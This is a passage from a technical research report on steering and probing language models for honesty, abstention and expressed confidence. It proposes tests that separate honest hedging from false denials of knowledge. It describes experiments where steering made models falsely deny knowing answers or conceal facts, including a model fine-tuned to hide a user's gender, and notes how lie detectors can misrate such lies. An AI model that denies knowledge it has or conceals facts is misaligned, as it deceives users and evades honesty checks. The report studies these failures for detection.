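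In the pairs used by Itai and colleagues, the model may invent an author for *Starlight Reverie* and so abstain on neither prompt. This explanation fits Aaliyan's results less well, since the Llama model abstained on 82% of the tests of missing knowledge. Those prompts may have differed more in topic.

Son and colleagues call the shared part dominant because each direction, scaled to length one, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the axis halfway between the two. The cosines between the two directions show their overlap more clearly than these projections do, because even perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71 on the axis halfway between them.

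A low cosine between an honesty direction and one abstention direction is therefore weak evidence that the honesty direction does not affect abstention. It would be better to compare the honesty direction with both a direction built from questions the model actually declined and similar ones it answered, and a direction for known and unknown entities.

### Different directions, similar effects

The directions' steering effects overlap more than one would expect from some of their cosine similarities. Itai and colleagues found that adding any of the three directions at certain middle layers made the model abstain more on answerable questions, while adding random directions had no clear effect. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about fictional entities but hardly affected abstention on harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected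 both of the other categories.

In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harm, which was meant to reduce safety refusals, the model no longer admitted its ignorance and invented an actress who had played her.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of refusals. The refusal directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and stronger steering made it refuse harmless prompts too. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

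Aaliyan's results suggest the opposite. Removing the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, but abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change within the noise. The type of intervention may matter. Removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, whereas subtracting a large multiple of it can push that component far below zero, which may disturb other behaviour.

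The reason a model gives for refusing also matters for honesty. In an example from Son and colleagues, steering along the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share made the model talk more about what it couldn't know, while steering along the corresponding part of the safety direction made it talk more about safety. Steering along the knowledge part could change "I won't help with that" to "I have no information about that". If the model has the information, this replaces an honest refusal with a false denial without changing the number of refusals.

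### Subtracting a lie direction and getting lies

Al Zami and colleagues provide the most direct link to honesty by steering with their knowledge direction, which contrasts questions the model can answer with unanswerable ones. A higher score means a denial is more likely to be a lie.

In a small experiment, they steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct along this direction while it answered questions from the knowledge-report dataset, without pressuring it. Subtracting the direction raised the share of replies denying knowledge from 5% to 70%. At double the strength, the model denied knowledge in 17 of 20 cases. Random directions of the same size as in the first test raised the share by at most 10 percentage points.

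The model still gave the answers when the researchers checked for them separately. The denials were therefore false, and lost memory doesn't explain them.

Subtracting the lying direction produced the lies here, although someone who wanted a more honest model would naturally subtract it. Subtraction also lowers the score along the direction at the steered layer, so the detector would tend to rate these new lies as more honest. The lies make sense if the direction represents whether the model has an answer. Subtracting it would then make the model behave as if it had none, and an honest model in that state would say "I don't know."

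Adding the direction had no usable effect, so the experiment does not provide a way to make the model admit knowledge it falsely denies having. Steering also did not change the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. The observed effect may be limited to hazardous questions or to the dataset's format, in which the user asks only whether the model knows the answer.

A second small experiment used the model that Liars' Bench had fine-tuned to conceal a user's gender. The model revealed the gender more often when steered with a knowledge direction rebuilt in it than with one random direction, but this happened whether the researchers added or subtracted the knowledge direction. Every disclosure followed an earlier message that hinted the user was male. This looks more like disrupted concealment than a controlled increase in honesty. Al Zami and colleagues call both experiments only suggestive.

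They also steered with their persona contrasts and with the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions. In 27 role-play scenarios, the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact, and a reader scored each answer 1 for disclosing it, 0.5 for partly disclosing it and 0 for hiding it. The average score without steering was 0.48. Steering towards deception with the extended contrast lowered it to 0.20. Steering the same distance towards honesty raised it to 0.61, but the 95% interval for that change starts at zero. Steering towards honesty with the instruction-trained probe gave 0.50, practically no change. These figures are rough because there were so few scenarios, but they too suggest that it is easier to make a model conceal a fact than disclose one.

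### Counting false denials

TruthfulQA counts a false "I don't know" as true, and MASK doesn't count it as a lie, so steering that only produced such denials could look successful on both. To check for this, one can steer the model on questions it is known to answer correctly and count how often it denies knowing the answer.

Itai and colleagues' over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, comes close to this. But a model with 4 billion parameters may not know the answer to every answerable question, so some of those abstentions may be honest. Their judge also counts requests for clarification and safety refusals as abstentions.

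A stricter version has four steps:

1. With steering off, ask each question neutrally ten times and keep those the model answers correctly every time. Recognising the name in the question isn't enough.
2. With steering on, ask the same questions in two ways. In one version, ask for the answer. In the other, ask only whether the model knows it, since this makes denial easy. Use the strength intended for practice and some weaker and stronger settings.
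3. Whenever the model denies knowledge, ask for its best answer in a new conversation with steering still on. A new conversation prevents the model from simply staying consistent with its denial.
4. Repeat the test with random directions that change the model's predictions equally, and with questions the model can't answer.

The third step distinguishes a lie from a lapse of memory:

| Reply to a known question | Best answer with steering on | Likely interpretation |
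|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Correct | False denial |
| "I don't know" | Wrong or none | Steering has impaired recall |
| "I'd rather not say" | Correct | Evasion or refusal, but no false claim |
| A wrong answer | Correct | Possible lie, or an unstable answer |

If a model states the correct answer in its reasoning and then denies knowing it in its final reply, researchers can tell that the denial is false without asking a follow-up question.

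A direction that helps the model admit ignorance should raise denials of knowledge on questions it can't answer and leave them near zero on questions it can answer. If denials rise about equally on both, the direction makes the model abstain regardless of what it knows.

The test needs a few hundred known questions to rule out a low rate of false denials. If a steered model makes no false denials in 20 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With none in 300 questions, the upper limit is 1%. The questions should also cover several subjects, including sensitive ones, since the knowledge direction affected answers to hazardous questions but not to general knowledge questions.

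The same check is useful for methods that make the effects of steering permanent, because a tendency to deny knowledge would then affect every conversation. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train a model to reproduce the benefits of steering without intervention at run time, aiming for it to admit ignorance instead of hallucinating. To check such a model, one would select the known questions using the original model and count denials in the trained one.

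## Separating honesty from certainty when building or using a direction

If an honesty direction responds to certainty, developers can change the data used to find it, edit the direction itself, or limit when they apply it. They first have to decide what to remove, because researchers disagree about whether expressing the right amount of certainty is part of honesty.

### Is calibrated hedging part of honesty?

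On a narrow view, honesty depends only on whether assertions match beliefs. Ren and colleagues designed MASK around this view, so a confident lie and a hesitant one count the same.

Honesty can be defined more broadly to include conveying how sure one is. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want a model's hedges to match its internal confidence, and call this a form of honesty. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define honesty alignment as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. They judge stated confidence against actual accuracy, so a model should be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

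Yona and colleagues proposed a faithfulness score in 2024 that makes the broader view measurable. For a reply with one claim, the score is 1 − |expressed certainty − internal confidence|. The table shows scores for the question about Australia's capital, assuming that a flat answer has an expressed certainty of 1 and "I think ..., but I'm not sure" has 0.5.

| Neutral answers | Reply | Narrow view | Faithfulness |
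|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 20 of 20 | "It's Canberra." | Honest | 1 |
| Canberra, 20 of 20 | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." | False about the model | 0.5 |
| Canberra, 12 of 20 | "It's Canberra." | Honest, if the model has a belief | 0.6 |
| Canberra, 12 of 20 | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." | Honest | 0.9 |
| Canberra, 20 of 20 | "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure." | Lie | 0.5 |
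| Sydney, 20 of 20 | "It's Sydney." | Honest | 1 |

The needless hedge in the second row counts as dishonest on both views. On the broader view, it understates the model's confidence. On the narrow view, "I'm not sure" is itself a false assertion, because the model has no doubt about the answer. The narrow objection is weaker for "It's probably Canberra", which makes no explicit claim about the model's state of mind.

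The two views differ on the unhedged guess in the third row. It is acceptable under the narrow view if it is the model's leading answer, but under the broader view it overstates the model's confidence. Supporters of the broader view differ on the confident error in the last row. Yona, Geva and Matias would call it an honest mistake, but it fails the standard of Ni and colleagues because the model is certain and wrong.

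The faithfulness score can't replace a lie label because it gives the hedged lie and the needlessly hedged truth the same score of 0.5. It also leaves out replies that give no answer, so a false "I don't know" doesn't lower the model's score.

The case for the broader view is mainly practical. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, withholding them all would discard the 60% that are right, while stating them flatly would mislead users about the other 40%. Hedging keeps the correct answers and warns the user. But the warning has to vary with the question. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

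The narrow view has the advantage of separating overstating a guess, which calls for better calibration, from concealing information, which calls for a different remedy. Someone monitoring a model for concealment would not want an alarm for every overconfident guess.

The narrow view is also easier to implement with a single direction. Suppose internal confidence and expressed certainty are each +1 or −1 and lie along separate axes. A direction that subtracts certainty from confidence gives 0 when they match, −2 for an overstatement and +2 for a needless hedge, so one threshold can catch overstatements or needless hedges, but not both. The broader view therefore requires two measurements, unless the model represents the mismatch itself along some direction. Even someone who holds the broader view has reason to build an honesty direction that ignores certainty and to handle hedging separately.

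### Balancing the examples

The most direct remedy is to make the honest and dishonest examples equally hedged. The earlier persona example, with 100 honest replies and 100 lies, had 20 unhedged truths, 80 hedged truths, 90 unhedged lies and 10 hedged lies. Discarding replies until each of these four groups has 10 would balance the data but leave only 40 of the 200 replies.

Comparing truths and lies at the same level of certainty is less wasteful. This method subtracts the average flat lie from the average flat truth, does the same for the hedged replies, and averages the two differences. In the toy model, both differences are (2, 0), so the resulting direction has no certainty component. If every reply is equally noisy, the result is about as precise as one from a balanced dataset of 92 replies. The 10 hedged lies are the main source of noise, so writing more of them would help most.

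In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe a convenient way to write hedged statements. They match levels of confidence to hedges, based on research into how people interpret these words: "possible" for about 50%, then "likely" and "very likely", and "certain" above 90%. They then either have another model work the hedge into the sentence or add a short hedge at the end, such as "It is likely."

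In a model that processes text from left to right, a hedge at the start of a sentence, such as "It is likely that", can change the activations on the words that follow, but a hedge at the end can't change the activations on the words before it. A balanced dataset should include hedges in both positions. It should also avoid very weak hedges in the lies, because "It is possible that the capital is Sydney" is such a weak claim that it may not be a lie.

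Denials of knowledge need balancing too. On the Liars' Bench dataset about a user's gender, which contains only denials, Al Zami and colleagues found that the knowledge-denial contrast had an AUROC of 0.436. When they rebuilt the persona contrasts inside the fine-tuned model, the best reached 0.641, still well within the random band. A contrast that relies on the difference between denying and claiming knowledge has little basis for separating responses that are all denials.

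Balancing is easy to check and doesn't require knowing how the model represents certainty. But it only controls for the properties someone thought to balance. Matching the amount of hedging doesn't balance length or negation, and it doesn't equalise internal confidence if the lies all come from questions the model can answer.

### Contrasts within one question

Comparing replies to the same question removes much of the remaining imbalance. Miao and Ungar did this for stated confidence. They asked each question with 11 different notes about how confident to be, and calculated

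**d**<sub>q</sub> = (average activation when the rating is above 75%) − (average activation when it is below 25%).

The steering direction is the average of **d**<sub>q</sub> over all questions with ratings in both ranges. Anything that stays the same for a question, such as its topic or difficulty, cancels in the subtraction.

To build an honesty direction, one would subtract the average activation for lies from the average activation for equally hedged honest replies to the same question, then average the differences over questions. This also holds the model's internal confidence roughly constant, because its usual answer to the question is the same whether it is lying or being honest. Balancing the wording alone can't do this.

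Miao and Ungar say that their design also controls for prompt framing, but that claim seems too strong. The notes produce the high and low ratings, so the two sides differ systematically in the instructions the model received. An honesty direction would have the same problem, since a model rarely answers a question both truthfully and falsely unless something in the prompt changes. Using several unrelated reasons to lie would make the direction less dependent on any one instruction. The method also excludes questions on which the model always lies or never lies.

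### Choosing the instruction pair

If the contrast has to come from instructions, their content matters. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, the study of about 2,000 probes mentioned earlier, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception. They used these pairs to train probes on Gemma 2 9B, following much the same recipe as Zou and colleagues.

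Two of the pairs treat certainty in opposite ways. In the bluffing pair, the honest instruction asks for calibrated confidence, and the dishonest one tells the model to sound certain when it isn't. In the evasion pair, the honest instruction asks for a direct answer, and the dishonest one tells the model to deflect or equivocate. A direction built from the bluffing pair will probably score hedging as honest, while one built from the evasion pair will probably score it as dishonest. The bluffing pair might suit someone who takes the broader view, but it is of little use to someone looking for concealment.

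Averaging the two directions might cancel their opposite responses to certainty while keeping whatever they share. If one is (1, −0.5) and the other (1, 0.5), where the second coordinate is certainty, the average is (1, 0). This is untested, and real pairs are unlikely to cancel this neatly, so the average would need checking on both hedged and unhedged sincere replies.

Choosing a suitable pair appears to help. Across ten datasets, the generic honest-or-deceptive pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, while the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from using a pair about lying under pressure on a part of MASK about known facts.

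Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, so the gain looks larger than someone choosing a pair in advance should expect. They also acknowledge that a pair may succeed for reasons unrelated to the kind of deception it names. A fairer procedure would choose the pair using one set of lies, test it on another, and compare the result with random directions.

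### Removing the confidence component

When new data isn't an option, one can edit the direction. If **h** is the honesty direction and **c** a confidence direction from the same layer, the part of **h** that is perpendicular to **c** is

**h**′ = **h** − ((**h** · **c**) / (**c** · **c**)) **c**.

In this report's first example, the honesty direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the confidence direction was (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, so **h**′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length one. Moving the activation along the confidence direction, from (2, 1) to (3, 1), now leaves the honesty score at 1.

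Kumaran separated two confidence directions in Gemma 4, and the same approach could be used to separate honesty from certainty. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.48, so the part of each that was perpendicular to the other kept 88% to 94% of its original length. Each of these parts still affected how often the model abstained. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

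The same two-way test is worth running on an honesty direction. Researchers would steer the model with the honesty direction after removing its confidence component, and then with the confidence direction after removing its honesty component. If only the second still changes the replies, the honesty direction probably represented little besides confidence.

Kumaran did not try the split in Gemma 3, where the cosine was about 0.80, because the remaining parts would have been hard to interpret. If the average honest reply and the average lie are two standard deviations apart along the honesty direction, and the noise is equal in all directions, the AUROC is 0.92. Removing a confidence direction whose cosine with the honesty direction is 0.48 lowers the AUROC to 0.89, and removing one whose cosine is 0.80 lowers it to 0.80.

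Removing **c** may discard real information about honesty. If **c** tracks the probability the model gives to its own statement, that probability should be low for lies, which would help detect them.

Projection can also damage an unconfounded honesty direction. Suppose honesty lies along the first axis, certainty lies along the second, and the honesty direction is (1, 0). If the confidence data contained some lies, and these were less confident than the honest replies, the confidence direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). The edited direction scores hedged replies as more honest, a confound that the projection created. Building the confidence direction only from sincere replies avoids this.

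A test set with equal hedging in its honest and dishonest examples helps to show whether the projection removed only a confound. If it did, the AUROC on this set should stay the same or rise, because certainty was adding noise. A clear fall suggests that the projection removed information about honesty.

Perpendicular directions can still have correlated scores. To make the scores uncorrelated, one can replace the fraction in the formula with (**h**ᵀΣ**c**) / (**c**ᵀΣ**c**), where Σ is again the covariance matrix. If **h** = (1, 0), **c** = (0, 1), and the two entries have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, ordinary projection leaves **h** unchanged, while this version gives (1, −0.8). The covariance should come from sincere replies. Otherwise, if honesty and certainty are correlated only because lies are less confident, this version would remove honesty along with certainty.

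Projection is quick and needs no new honesty data, but it removes only one direction for one kind of confidence, and models may represent each kind along several directions. It is therefore best used to supplement balanced data, and it is risky when the cosine between the honesty and confidence directions is high.

### Steering only when a gate opens

A gate leaves the direction alone and limits when it acts. Herbster and colleagues calculate each token's score along their honesty direction and steer only if it falls below a threshold *m*, the point where a logistic regression classifier is undecided between honest and dishonest. They tested two versions on Llama-3.3-70B:

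- The target method moves every token below *m* to a fixed score *s* = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest scores and α sets the strength.
- The mirror method adds 2α(*m* − ρ) to a token's score ρ. With α = 1, this moves it as far above the threshold as it was below.

For example, let *m* = 0, μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and α = 1, so that *s* = 2.5:

| Score before steering | After the target method | After the mirror method |
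|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary steering would have shifted all three tokens by the same amount. The gate leaves the third unchanged, and the mirror method barely changes the second.

On Llama, tokens from ordinary tasks such as exam questions often scored around or below the honesty threshold, although they weren't dishonest. The target method gave every token below the threshold a large push and reduced the model's abilities. The mirror method preserved those abilities much better because its pushes were small near the threshold. It also caused the least repetition in five-turn conversations, while ordinary steering caused the most.

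Gating limits side effects but doesn't separate honesty from certainty. If sincere hedged replies score low, the gate will open for them and steering will push them towards whatever scores as honest, perhaps a flat statement the model has no grounds for. The training data could make this more likely, because Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which the model either reports a mistake or deflects questions about it, and the deflections are presumably vaguer than the reports.

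Before using a gate, one should therefore count how often it opens on flat and hedged replies, both sincere and dishonest, and on honest denials of knowledge. If it opens on many sincere hedges, it might help to open it only when the honesty score is low and a separate probe indicates that the model knows the answer. This would protect honest guesses, but the gate would miss lies whenever the probe failed to detect that the model knows the answer.

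### Treating hedging as a separate target

Someone who wants a model to hedge appropriately can pursue that directly instead of expecting it from an honesty direction. Ji and colleagues steer along their hedging direction when a detector flags a likely error, with a strength that depends on the question:

α = clip(semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, 0, maximum).

Semantic uncertainty here is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If it is 0.8 and verbal uncertainty is 0.3, α is 0.5. If they are 0.2 and 0.6, the difference is negative, so clip sets α to zero. The method can therefore add missing hedges but can't remove needless ones, even though needless hedging is the one thing that counts as a fault under both views of honesty.

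The table gives averages over three question sets, in percent before and after steering. A confident error is a wrong answer that sounds sure.

| Model | Confident errors | All errors | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |

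Ji and colleagues wanted nuanced hedges rather than refusals, but on Llama they mostly got refusals. Confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 6.7 came from fewer wrong answers and only 3.4 from hedges added to wrong answers. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, so about 2 points of them must have replaced correct answers. Some of those refusals could be false denials of knowledge, although Ji and colleagues say the correct answers lost were ones with high measured uncertainty. On Qwen, most of the improvement came from hedging.

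Random vectors of the same strength also reduced Llama's confident errors, to an average of 28.0%. That is over two fifths of the full effect, so part of the benefit comes from disturbing the model whenever the detector predicts an error. The full method also requires sampling several answers to each question. A version that instead estimates both uncertainties with probes reduced confident errors only to 26.8%.

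Miao and Ungar adjust the model's numerical confidence rating instead of its words, and can raise or lower it. A probe first estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, which becomes the target rating. They then look up the steering strength that produces this rating on average. Qwen's average rating on maths problems was 66% without steering, 49% at a strength of −0.25 and 36% at −0.5. If the probe estimated a 40% chance of success, the matching strength would be about −0.42. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the adjustment can't disrupt its reasoning.

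Miao and Ungar measure the result by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On maths problems, it fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though these figures give improvements of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4 times. Each rating was an average over 50 samples, so a user who sees only one sample may get a less accurate rating.

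Training can make better hedging permanent. Eikema and colleagues sampled a model's answers, added hedges that matched how consistent the answers were, and fine-tuned the model on the result. For a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, average faithfulness across confidence levels rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to confidence. The original model reached only 0.58 when asked to express its uncertainty. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points across three datasets.

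Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a model might learn the style of faithful hedging without the substance, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. One could check for this by testing the model on questions about rare names that it answers consistently and questions about famous names that it answers inconsistently.

None of these methods would stop a model from lying. If a model tells the same lie every time, its sampled answers agree, so Ji and colleagues' formula would treat the model as certain and add no hedge. Miao and Ungar's probe estimates whether the model can find the right answer, which a lying model often can, so their method could raise the model's stated confidence just before it gives a false answer.
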